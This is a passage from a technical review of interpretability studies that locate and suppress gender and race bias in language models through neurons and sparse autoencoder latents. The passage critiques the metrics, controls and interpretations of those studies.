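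SCR can, however, tell a trained SAE from a randomized one. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma SAE's latents or gave the SAE random weights, its score with ten deletions fell from 0.208 to about zero. Other SAE measures are easier to do well on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The paper's main tests didn't include SCR or TPP, so it is unclear whether partly random SAEs would do well on those too.

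Descriptions of how SCR selects latents also differ. Chanin describes ranking them by the difference in average activation alone, without the factor vᵢ · P. This would not change the order in the three-latent example, but it could raise the rank of a latent whose direction has no effect on the probe's output. Chanin's scores closely match the published SAEBench results for the same SAE (0.287 against 0.284 with ten latents deleted), so both probably come from the same procedure and one of the descriptions is wrong.

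Researchers still use the tests. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) includes both, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to support a new way of training SAEs. The new method beat standard training at every sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it did so only when more than about 110 latents were active.

Someone who wants to remove gender from one particular classifier can skip ranking SAEs and instead delete latents one at a time, retrain the classifier's head after each deletion, and plot its worst-group accuracy beside the accuracy of a newly trained gender probe.

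## Finding neurons behind demographic predictions in language models

Researchers can look for gender in a language model without training a separate classifier, because the model itself predicts words such as "female" and "male". In *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a gradient score for this, integrated gap gradients (IG²). They used it to find "social bias neurons", which make a model favour one of two demographic words over the other. They then set these neurons to zero, a procedure they call bias neuron suppression.

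### The gap and its gradient

Liu and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in blanks in sentences. A typical prompt is "The Gender of this lonely person is ___." They combined 17 such templates with 600 positive and negative adjectives and compared the models' probabilities for the two words in each of 19 pairs, including "female" and "male", "Black" and "White", and "driver" and "doctor". This gave 193,800 prompts (17 × 600 × 19). They scored the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers, the kind that Arora and colleagues later used for their circuits.

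For one prompt, let G(w) be the gap between the two probabilities when a neuron has the value w:

G(w) = |P("female" | w) − P("male" | w)|.

If w̄ is the value that the model actually computes, the neuron's score is

IG² = w̄ · ∫₀¹ G′(αw̄) dα.

Only this neuron changes in the integral, so the exact formula given earlier for zeroing a single dimension applies. The score equals G(w̄) − G(0), the amount by which the gap shrinks when this neuron alone goes to zero. Ordinary integrated gradients don't have this property, because they change all dimensions together.

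Liu and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. A single forward pass with the neuron set to zero gives the exact answer, so applying the formula as written, one neuron at a time, would be slower than zeroing each neuron directly. The gradient saves time only if all the neurons in a layer rise from zero together, because 20 steps then score the whole layer, but this changes what the scores mean. Suppose two neurons a and b both equal 1, and the gap is a + b, capped at 1. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves the gap at 1, so each scores 0 when varied alone but ½ when both rise together.

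Researchers seem to have used the faster version, which moves a whole layer at once, judging by computing times. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also give a one-neuron formula, but they scored the roughly 458,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on 4,289 pairs of sentences in less than nine GPU hours. Moving one neuron at a time would have taken about 39 billion passes, or more than a million per second. Liu and colleagues probably moved whole layers too, since the literal formula would take 143 billion passes for the 193,800 prompts and BERT's 36,864 neurons. If so, none of the published scores is exactly the effect of zeroing one neuron.

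The gap between the two probabilities is a rough measure of bias. Suppose the model gives "female" a probability of 0.04 and "male" 0.02, and zeroing a neuron halves both. The gap falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so the neuron gets a high score, but "female" is still twice as likely as "male". The neuron may only make gender words in general more likely to fill the blank. The difference between the log probabilities would not change, so it would be a better choice of F.

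The adjective also may not be the cause of the gap. A model may give "male" a higher probability than "female" in "The gender of this person is ___", and adding "lonely" may not change the gap. Subtracting the gap for the sentence without an adjective would separate a stereotype about lonely people from a general tendency to predict one word.

Taking the absolute value can also hide large effects. If zeroing a neuron turns a lead of 0.2 for "female" into a lead of 0.2 for "male", the neuron's score is zero. Gamboa and colleagues avoid this by always subtracting the probability of the less stereotypical word from that of the more stereotypical one. A signed score is also the planned next step in *Fairness Pruning*, a project that zeroes small numbers of neurons. The score is meant to distinguish neurons that amplify bias from those that regulate it.

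### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Bias neuron suppression zeroes every neuron whose score is at least 20% of the highest score. Liu and colleagues tested the selection on FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text meant to counter stereotypes. With negative adjectives, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the gap between "female" and "male" by 22.98%, and doubling their values increased it by 29.05%. Zeroing or doubling the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly changed the gap.

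The reduction is almost guaranteed, because the score estimates how much setting a neuron to zero shrinks the gap. The doubling result is more informative, since the score doesn't measure what happens above the neuron's actual value. The random control is a weak comparison, because in a network with tens of thousands of neurons, most have almost no effect on any given word. The suppression also leaves 77% of the gap in place.

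In BERT, the method selected an average of 1.09 neurons for gender and 14.57 for ethnicity. The threshold depends on the top score, so the method always selects at least one neuron if any score is positive. An average of 1.09 means that one neuron usually scored more than five times as high as any other. This doesn't show that a single neuron controls gender bias, because that neuron could still account for only a small part of the gap.

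StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, provides a test on different sentences. Each item has three versions, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a nonsensical one with "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotypical version to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage for which it prefers a meaningful version to the nonsensical one. The benchmark combines them as

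combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| BERT, IG² neurons zeroed | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| RoBERTa | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| RoBERTa, IG² neurons zeroed | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
| RoBERTa, neurons for either word zeroed | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
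| FairBERTa | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| FairBERTa, IG² neurons zeroed | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |

Suppression lowers the stereotype score by four to five points and the language modelling score by less than one. It reduces RoBERTa's stereotype score slightly more than the retraining that produced FairBERTa, and it also reduces FairBERTa's. These results are the best evidence for the method because the test sentences differ from the prompts used to compute the gradients.

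For the fifth row, Liu and colleagues instead zeroed every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients found important for either of the two demographic words. The model then did worse than random guessing at telling sense from nonsense. Neurons that help predict "female" or "male" evidently help predict many other words too, which is a good reason to score the gap instead. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, if the second set of neurons was much larger. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) applies the older kind of score, which researchers developed to locate factual knowledge, to stereotypes in nine social categories.

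The selected neurons were very specific to the words in the prompt. BERT had an average of 14.57 selected neurons for ethnicity, and 10.97 of them stayed the same when only the template changed. When the pair of words or the type of adjective changed, an average of just 0.34 stayed the same. Liu and colleagues take the first number as a sign of accuracy, because the neurons don't depend on the prompt's grammar. The second number is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons store ethnicity, because a neuron that did should matter for both "Black" and "Asian", and for both "lazy" and "clever".

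### Three newer models in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues applied IG² to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B. They took their prompts from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. They removed the group, asked the model to fill in the blank and computed the gradient of the gap between the two answers. They did this in English, Chinese, German and Filipino for seven kinds of bias. They then zeroed the 500 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.1% of those in Llama.

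They compared this with a method that uses no gradients, activation probability entropy. For each neuron, it records the share p_b of texts of type b on which the neuron is active, such as texts with gender stereotypes, texts with age stereotypes and neutral texts from Wikipedia. It divides these shares by their sum to get p′_b, then computes

H = −Σ p′_b log p′_b.

A neuron active on 45% of gender texts and 2.5% of each of the other two types has an entropy of 0.39, while one active equally often on all three has an entropy of 1.10. The method keeps neurons with low entropy that are often active on one type of biased text. It therefore finds neurons that respond to a topic, whether or not they affect the model's answer. It may also find neurons that respond to style, since Wikipedia articles are written differently from CrowS-Pairs sentences.

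To measure bias, Gamboa and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. They used the questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical answers / answers naming a person − 1).

Since every answer other than "unknown" is wrong, this simplifies to the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of counter-stereotypical ones. A model that gives 40% "unknown" answers, 48% stereotypical answers and 12% counter-stereotypical answers scores 0.36. The table shows the scores before and after zeroing the IG² neurons.

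| Language | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| English | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Overall, the score fell by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Zeroing the neurons with low entropy reduced it by only 20%, 1% and 5%, and raised Llama's score in German from 0.21 to 0.30. The German questions are all about gender, so that row is the clearest test for gender. The gender bias disappeared in Llama and fell by more than a third in Gemma, but it hardly changed in Olmo.

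However, a model scores zero both when it always answers "unknown" and when it guesses at random. Gamboa and colleagues don't report how often the edited models answered "unknown", but they tested general ability with multiple-choice exams in the same four languages. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 43.2% in Llama, from 57.1% to 52.7% in Gemma and from 41.0% to 39.5% in Olmo. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Llama therefore lost over a third of its advantage over guessing, Gemma about a seventh and Olmo about a tenth. Damage to the model may explain part of Llama's 85% improvement, so Olmo's smaller improvement is more convincing.

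Removing fewer neurons may avoid the problem. In *Fairness Pruning*, models kept 99.49% of their performance on general benchmarks after 40 neurons were removed, and removing five was enough to change biased answers significantly in models with one to three billion parameters.

The study also lacks a control that removes random neurons, which would have been especially useful given how bias was scored. The score is a weighted average over the 150 stereotypes on which the unedited model was most biased, with the most weight on the strongest. An edit that randomly raised some stereotypes' scores and lowered others would still tend to lower this average, since the selection leaves out most of the stereotypes whose scores could rise. The entropy method gives some idea of the size of this effect, because it removed at least as many neurons per type of bias, but those neurons may have had little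 influence on any answer.

Gamboa and colleagues also selected 500 neurons separately for each type of bias and compared the lists. In Llama, an average of 35% of the gender neurons also appeared in each of the other lists. Across the three models, the overlap between two lists ranged from 11% to 81%, while two random lists would share about 0.1%. The researchers suggest that biases about gender, nationality and social class are central to how the models handle other biases. The neurons may instead influence any one-word answer to a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Repeating the selection with pairs unrelated to demographics, such as "cats" and "dogs", would show how many of the 500 neurons are specific to people.

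### Fixing values before the output

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) raise three objections to IG² in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*. First, neurons in early layers have little effect on the output once many later layers have transformed their signal. Second, the method compares only two words at a time, so given the pairs "driver"/"doctor" and "waiter"/"lawyer", it never compares "driver" with "waiter". Third, it provides no way to find the adjectives or nouns that trigger the most biased predictions.

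Their own method first ranks candidate words by the entropy of the model's predictions. A word like "nurturing" ranks high if it makes the model nearly certain of a person's gender. They then compute integrated gradients for the values that enter the model's final projection layer, which turns a code into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They do this with two different outputs:

- **Forward:** the prompt describes a person with a trigger word, and F is 1 divided by the entropy of the predicted demographic groups.
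- **Backward:** the prompt names the group, and F is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the predicted trigger words differ between groups.

Both outputs can compare more than two groups at once, but the forward output grows without limit as the model becomes certain. With two groups, it is 1.4 when the model predicts 50% for each, 3.1 for 90% and 10%, and 17.9 for 99% and 1%. A few prompts with very confident predictions can therefore dominate the average score.

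Finally, Lin and colleagues set the top 10 to 40% of the values to a constant between −2 and 2. They tested the result on the gender items in StereoSet and on WinoBias, where the model chooses a pronoun in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because ___ did not like the design." The WinoBias gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chooses the stereotypical pronoun and how often it chooses the other.

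| Edit | Llama-3.1: stereotype score | Llama-3.1: language score | Llama-3.1: WinoBias gap | Llama-3.2: stereotype score | Llama-3.2: language score | Llama-3.2: WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 100 | 25.3 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 91.4 |
| IG² | 77.3 | 100 | 14.6 | 44.7 | 66.4 | 0.3 |
| Forward | 68.8 | 100 | 5.1 | 69.6 | 97.7 | 18.7 |
| Backward | 69.8 | 98.4 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 98.4 | 3.0 |
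| Random, forward settings | – | – | 25.7 | – | – | 53.6 |

IG² suppression either leaves Llama's StereoSet results unchanged or severely degrades them. The percentages fit a test in which the model picks one of the three versions, so a model that guessed would choose a meaningful one 66.7% of the time. After IG² suppression, Llama-3.2 chose a meaningful version 66.4% of the time and had almost no preference among the three, so it was effectively guessing. Lin and colleagues call this degradation unacceptable in practice and point out that a model with random outputs shows hardly any bias.

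However, their combined score doesn't penalise guessing enough. Guessing would score 66.7, which is higher than the best combined score for gender in either Llama model (64.1, from the backward method). The new methods are clearly better than guessing because they preserve the model's language ability, but the combined score doesn't reflect this.

The method's advantage over IG² also depends on the model. On WinoBias, IG² reduced the gap in a third model, Mistral-7B, from 22.5 to 2.3 points with little damage, while the forward and backward methods reduced it only to 17.9 and 12.4.

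On Bias in Bios, where the models had to name a person's profession, the backward method cut Llama-3.1's true positive gap from 28.5 to 6.5 points, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.2%. IG² reduced the gap only to 27.8 points. In Llama-3.2, the backward method cut the gap from 25.6 to 10.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0%.

In Llama-3.1, changing random neurons left the WinoBias gap unchanged, which supports the choice of neurons for that model. In Llama-3.2, changing random neurons reduced the gap from 91.4 to 53.6, about half the reduction the forward method achieved. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that the bias doesn't decrease at all without attribution.

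They chose the share of neurons and the constant from a grid of 20 combinations. They had separate validation and test halves for most of the data, but the scores in the published grid for the chosen settings match the final results, so the grid seems to show test scores. If they also used it to choose the settings, the results are too optimistic.

In the grid, setting the forward method's neurons to zero gave Llama-3.1 stereotype scores between 71.4 and 78.1 on the gender items, depending on the number of neurons. The original score was 77.3, and the chosen setting, which fixes 10% of the values at 2, gave 68.8. If these neurons held only the bias, zeroing them should have worked at least as well as fixing them at 2.

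The projection layer is linear, which explains why the constant matters. The score of word k is a weighted sum Σⱼ W_kj hⱼ of the values hⱼ. Fixing the selected values at C removes their contribution and adds the same amount to the difference between "she" and "he" for every input:

C × Σ (W_she,j − W_he,j), summed over the selected neurons.

With a suitable C, this amount can offset a general preference for "he". The edit then corrects the output without removing the model's information about gender.

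Lin and colleagues tested their objection about early layers by repeating the procedure on the first layer. For gender in Llama-3.1, the average forward score was about 17,000 times smaller there than at the end of the model. Editing the first layer still worked better than such low scores would suggest, so a low gradient score is a poor reason to ignore an early layer. The edit lowered the stereotype score for gender from 77.3 to 75.6, and for nationality it did as well as editing the last layer. In Llama-3.2, the backward method worked much better for nationality in the first layer than in the last.

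### Rewriting sentences in another gender

A stereotype benchmark can't show whether a neuron has anything to do with gendered language in general. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tests this by asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite a sentence in feminine, masculine or gender-neutral form, then repeating the request with some neurons masked.

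They chose the neurons using activations rather than gradients. For each neuron, they compared its activations on sentences of one gender (feminine, masculine or neutral) with those on the other two, using the standardised difference in means, the difference in the log odds of being active, and the relative difference in means. A neuron counts as feminine if its combined score is highest for feminine sentences and passes several thresholds. To produce a feminine rewrite, they masked the masculine and neutral neurons. If the selection is right, the output should contain at least as many feminine words as before and fewer masculine or neutral ones.

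The table shows the changes on the larger of their two datasets, as a percentage of all words in the output.

| Model and requested form | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama, feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama, masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
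| Llama, neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Five of the six rows have the expected signs, but the changes are tiny. An increase of 0.17 points is one extra feminine word in about 590 words. Selecting neurons by entropy had much larger effects in the wrong direction, such as lowering the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites by 4 points.

You and colleagues conclude that their method is more precise. But the test favours neurons that do very little, because masking irrelevant neurons would change nothing and so have no unwanted effects. They don't report a control with random neurons. When they varied the selection thresholds on their smaller dataset, the change in feminine words ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 points, with +0.07 at the thresholds they adopted. These differences are small enough that they could be noise.

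Human ratings look better. With masking, the share of outputs judged to have the requested gender rose from 85% to 99% for one annotator and from 87% to 94% for the other. One of them also judged that fewer rewrites kept the original meaning, down from 93% to 86%. Masking the feminine neurons and asking for a feminine sentence would be a more informative test. If the model could still write one, the neurons would not be necessary for feminine language.

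### Gender in early layers and in late ones

Different studies can locate gender neurons in quite different layers of the same model. Gamboa and colleagues found most bias neurons in the last two of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. You and colleagues, using their larger dataset, found 47% of that model's gender neurons in the first six layers and only 13% in the last six. They found 78% in the first six layers of Qwen.

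Activation statistics pick out neurons that respond to words such as "she" and "actress" in the input, which the model processes first. IG² instead picks out neurons that change the probability of the next word. A neuron in the last layer affects that probability almost directly, while later computations can weaken or duplicate the effect of an early neuron. One would therefore expect IG² to select neurons concentrated near the output even if the model represented gender in every layer.

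In the smaller models, the last of 12 layers contained 55.7% of BERT's bias neurons and 36.4% of RoBERTa's. In FairBERTa, the last layer contained 26.4% and the first two layers contained 26.0%, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa's first two. Liu and colleagues suggest that retraining reduces bias by moving these neurons away from the output. But they select neurons using a threshold set relative to the highest score. If retraining only weakened the strongest late neurons, the threshold would drop, and early neurons whose small effects had not changed could pass it. The number of selected neurons could then stay about the same, as it did. Publishing the scores would show whether any early neuron had become more influential.

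*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses the gradients of a model's weights instead of selecting neurons. For a sentence like "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", it computes how training would change the weights to make "she" more likely, and does the same for "he". A small encoder compresses the gradient for the correct word into one number between −1 and 1, and a decoder uses this number to predict the difference between the two gradients. Adding a multiple of the decoder's output to the weights permanently changes how likely the model is to predict each pronoun. The encoder's number distinguished "she" from "he" well in all seven models tested. The method reduced gender bias most when combined with INLP, and its results for race and religion were weaker. Its "feature neuron" belongs to the added encoder, so it doesn't show where the language model represents gender.

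The prompts used for IG² are also poorly suited to finding a stored attribute. "The Gender of this lonely person is ___" doesn't indicate the person's gender, so the model has none to store. The neurons that influence the answer may hold an association between loneliness and gender, or a preference for one word. To find neurons that store a person's gender, researchers would need prompts that reveal it, as the biographies do.

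Zeroing neurons in the last layer also cannot erase gender from the earlier layers. Those layers have already computed their codes, so a probe on them would be exactly as accurate as before. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Gamboa and colleagues trained new probes on the edited models. After suppressing neurons in an earlier layer, researchers could train a probe on each subsequent layer to test whether the suppression removes information about gender or only changes which word the model chooses.

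## Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition of gender and race

A language model that no longer associates nurses with women should still refer to a sister as "she". The suppression studies in the previous section mostly tested stereotypes and general ability, and did not check whether this kind of recognition survived. If the same neurons or SAE latents support both stereotypes and recognition, deleting the ones with the highest gradient scores will damage both.

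Two recent studies tested this and seem to disagree. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, report that they reduced stereotypes in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model still recognised the gender and race associated with names. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found stereotypes and factual gender "severely entangled" in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

### Labelling names and professions

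Shan and Mueller gave the instruction-tuned Gemma lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one, such as "Asian" after "Ming". There were five tasks:

- choose a race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic) for a name;
- choose a gender for a name;
- choose a race for a profession;
- choose a gender for a profession;
- choose an education level for a profession, from high school to doctorate.

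The two name tasks measure recognition. They use 400 names, 50 for each of the eight combinations of race and gender. The unedited model labelled race correctly for 94.9% of the names and gender for 87.3%. The race and gender tasks for professions measure stereotyping, since "cashier" gives no information about any particular person. Education is different because many professions require a degree.

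For professions, the bias measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers P and a reference distribution R:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)), summed over the labels c.

For race and gender, R gives every label the same probability. For education, R is the distribution of education levels among workers in that profession, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The published numbers are consistent with a base-2 logarithm, so a profession that always gets the same label scores 1 for gender and 2 for race. The unedited model averaged 0.686 for gender and 0.910 for race.

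Each of the 41 professions appears only eight times per task, so these scores are coarse. A model that picked a race at random each time would still average about 0.32, because eight answers rarely split evenly among four labels.

### Four ways of choosing latents

The edits use published SAEs for the vectors that pass between Gemma's layers. For each task, Shan and Mueller ranked the latents in each layer twice, once by integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero and the log probability of the model's answer as F) and once by the correlation between a latent's activation and the label the model chose. They expected correlation to find latents that respond to demographic information in the input, and gradients to find latents that influence the output.

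They took the top 100 latents per layer from each ranking and compared four sets: the gradient set, the correlation set, the latents in both, and the latents only in the gradient set. They zeroed each set at the last token of the name or profession, just before the model writes the label. According to an appendix, they did this at every other layer. With 42 layers, a full set would then contain about 2,100 latents, far more than the 55 that SHIFT removed from its profession classifier.

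The cutoff is 100 latents because, in most layers, the top 100 account for 75 to 85% of the total absolute gradient score, and the next 100 would typically add only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Gender and race

The table shows the results for latents chosen on name prompts and on profession prompts. Lower bias scores are better.

| Prompts and set | Race: names correct (%) | Race: profession bias | Gender: names correct (%) | Gender: profession bias |
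|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.9 | 0.910 | 87.3 | 0.686 |
| Names, gradient | 92.9 | 0.599 | 88.0 | 0.644 |
| Names, correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 | 87.5 | 0.656 |
| Names, in both | 95.1 | 1.784 | 87.5 | 0.688 |
| Names, gradient only | 93.1 | 0.615 | 88.1 | 0.638 |
| Professions, gradient | 94.3 | 0.700 | 87.3 | 0.662 |
| Professions, correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 | 87.6 | 0.690 |
| Professions, in both | 94.6 | 0.911 | 87.5 | 0.693 |
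| Professions, gradient only | 94.5 | 0.653 | 87.3 | 0.663 |

With the gradient set from name prompts, race bias fell by 34.2% and gender bias by 6.1%. Accuracy on names fell by 2.1% for race and rose by 0.8% for gender.

The gender result is much weaker than it looks, because the 6.1% reduction seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328. A profession scores 1 if all eight answers are the same and 0.46 if one differs, a difference of 0.54. "CEO" and "supervisor" each improved by exactly 0.54, and "cook" improved by 0.59, which is what one different answer out of seven would produce. Nearly all other professions stayed the same, and these three improvements add up to 1.67, almost all of the total change over the 41 professions (41 × 0.042 = 1.72).

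Shan and Mueller interpret the small effect on most professions as a sign that the latents encode broad gender markers. They interpret the stable name accuracy as a sign that gender bias is fairly separate from gender recognition, but an edit that changes hardly any answers would leave recognition intact even if the two were not separate.

The race result is better evidence because it involves many more answers. Scores improved by 1.27 for engineers, 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.09 for cashiers, but got worse for janitors, carpenters and a few others. The edit moved the average score about halfway from its original value to 0.32, the score random answers would produce.

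The edit may simply have made the model's answers more random. A name like "Chakravarthy" is strong evidence for one label, while "cashier" is weak evidence for any, so a general disturbance would change the profession answers first, lowering the bias score but leaving most names correctly labelled. The correlation sets, which are the same size, raised race bias, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the improvement. But Shan and Mueller don't report a control with random latents of similar activation.

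They also excluded answers such as "None" and "Unknown" before computing the scores. Declining to assign a race is arguably the best response to "cashier", but it does not count toward the score. If an edit leaves only one valid answer for a profession, that profession gets the worst possible score.

The latents in both rankings seem like the best candidates for storing race, since they vary with the label and influence it. Zeroing the ones chosen on race–name prompts raised race bias by 96%, to 1.784 out of a possible 2, so the model gave almost every profession a single race. Some of this increase may come from lost answers, since the sets of shared latents changed the number of usable answers by more than a quarter for 21% of professions, averaged over all tasks, compared with about 2% for the gradient sets.

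This does not clearly show that the shared latents restrain bias. The gradient set, which includes them, reduces bias to 0.599, or to 0.615 without them, so their effect depends almost entirely on what else the edit removes. The shared latents chosen on race–profession prompts had no effect, with a score of 0.911.

Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but they also write that race bias is "deeply entangled" with recognition. This second claim rests mainly on the correlation set from race–profession prompts, which lowered accuracy on names by 14.5%. The two statements are compatible only if independence means that some edit can reduce stereotypes with little loss of recognition, rather than that the two use separate parts of the model. In that sense, their results support independence more strongly for race than for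 gender, although they describe the opposite.

### Collapse onto Bachelor's degrees

The results for education reversed the ranking of the methods. The next table shows the effects of zeroing latents chosen on education prompts.

| Set | Education | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.692 | 0.686 | 0.910 |
| Gradient | 2.969 | 0.619 | 0.821 |
| Correlation | 1.172 | 0.656 | 0.937 |
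| In both | 1.600 | 0.652 | 0.893 |
| Gradient only | 2.872 | 0.614 | 0.823 |

The gradient set raised the education score by 75.5%, while the correlation set lowered it by 30.7%. Shan and Mueller call the gradient set's result "prior collapse", because the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for very different professions. Before the edit, it answered "Bachelor" for teachers 75% of the time and "Master" 25%. Afterwards, it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, the share of "Bachelor" rose from 25% to 86%, and "Master", previously the most common answer, disappeared.

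If the model always gives the same answer c, the divergence is log(1/R(c)), which grows as fewer people in the profession have that level of education. It is 1 when half of them do, but 4.3 when only 5% do. An average of 2.97 corresponds to always naming a level that about 13% of workers have.

Shan and Mueller suggest that the deleted latents held statistical shortcuts, and that without them the model returned to the most frequent education level in its training data, but they didn't measure that frequency. The unedited model's most common answer across all professions was "Associate" (40.5%), ahead of "Bachelor" (31.1%), so the edited model did not simply return to the unedited model's most common answer.

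A lower score also doesn't always mean more realistic answers. After zeroing the correlation set, the model gave lawyers a doctorate 43% of the time, down from 100%, and a Bachelor's degree 29% of the time. It answered "High school" for teachers 12% of the time. These answers are more varied, but for lawyers they are probably less accurate. The paper's main text says lawyers became more concentrated on doctorates, which is impossible because they started at 100%.

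Every gradient-based set for which Shan and Mueller report an education score made that score worse, including sets chosen to reduce stereotypes. The set chosen on gender–profession prompts raised it to 2.266, and the set chosen on race–profession prompts raised it to 2.018. All of these sets also reduced gender or race bias. A simpler explanation may be that they contain some of what the model uses to connect a profession with a label. Losing that connection reduces bias when the label is a race, but it also makes the model worse at matching professions to degrees.

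The education latents reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than any set chosen for gender. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stereotype has its own mechanism. It also shows why name recognition is too narrow a test of what an edit leaves intact. A model could still label names correctly after losing much of its information about professions.

### Latents for formal language

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* showed that most of SHIFT's effect came from latents for individual words. The highest-scoring latents in Gemma look quite different. Shan and Mueller list five from the name tasks, in layers 29 to 39, and none responds mainly to names or demographic words. These latents respond to numbers and time periods, dates, programming syntax, scientific and technical terms, and code.

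According to Shan and Mueller, the model associates formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. If so, removing these latents would weaken stereotypes about professions without affecting the model's knowledge of names. This would require the latents to be more active on "engineer" than on "janitor", for example, but the paper doesn't report their activations by profession.

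The latents may instead reflect the format of the task. The prompt requires exactly eight lines, each with a word, a hyphen and a label, which looks more like code or a data table than prose. F is the log probability of the chosen label, so a latent scores high if it helps the model produce any label in the right place, even if it doesn't affect which one. Liu and colleagues designed integrated gap gradients to avoid this problem by scoring the difference between two demographic words.

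Two other results fit this explanation. The gradient set's effect was almost as strong without the latents it shared with the correlation set, so latents outside the top correlations with race produced nearly all of it. The gradient sets also made the output messier, which Shan and Mueller measured with perplexity. Perplexity is higher when another language model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts the text less well. It rose by an average of 30% for the gradient sets, compared with 4% for the correlation sets.

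However, formatting damage can't explain all of the reduction in bias. The gradient set from race–name prompts produced the largest reduction in race bias but raised perplexity by only 3.4%. The set from gender–profession prompts raised perplexity by 70.5% but reduced gender bias by only 3.5%.

Shan and Mueller also write that zeroing latents in a well-trained SAE is equivalent to setting the original activations to their average. That can't be true of latents that are active on nearly every line, and some of these latents may be.

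### Other prompts and models

When Shan and Mueller reversed the prompts so that the label came before the word, as in "Asian - Ming", the result for race no longer held. Every edit for race made the model less accurate on names and more biased on professions. Edits for gender still reduced bias, but usually made the model less accurate. The introduction nevertheless presents the reversed prompts as evidence that the conclusions hold under other framings, while an appendix describes the results from these prompts as inverted.

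The position of the edit may explain the difference. With reversed prompts, the edit applies to the label's last token, after the model has already predicted the label. Since the prompt also fixes the order of the words, the edit can influence only the labels on later lines. A fairer test would edit the position from which the model predicts the label.

The edit worked better on ordinary sentences. Winogender contains 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the profession's usual gender. Zeroing the gradient set from gender–profession prompts raised accuracy on these 240 sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. Judging from the other published figures, accuracy on sentences that follow the stereotype fell only from about 87% to 85%, so the edit removed most of the advantage that stereotypical sentences had.

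This is the paper's best evidence that a gender stereotype can be reduced selectively, but it doesn't favour gradient selection. The correlation set reached 78.6%, and the latents shared by both sets reached 78.3%, even though the shared latents had slightly increased bias in the labelling task. The gap between the gradient set and the shared latents is about three sentences. Because such different sets gave nearly the same improvement, a control with random latents is especially important.

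The results also depend on the model. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, gradient selection reduced gender bias by 24% without lowering accuracy on names. Race was harder to study because the unedited model labelled only 61.8% of names correctly. For Llama, Shan and Mueller found that gradient scores from existing SAEs were zero or too low to use, so they could compare the models' answers but not the edits.

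### Factual gender and stereotypes in GKnow

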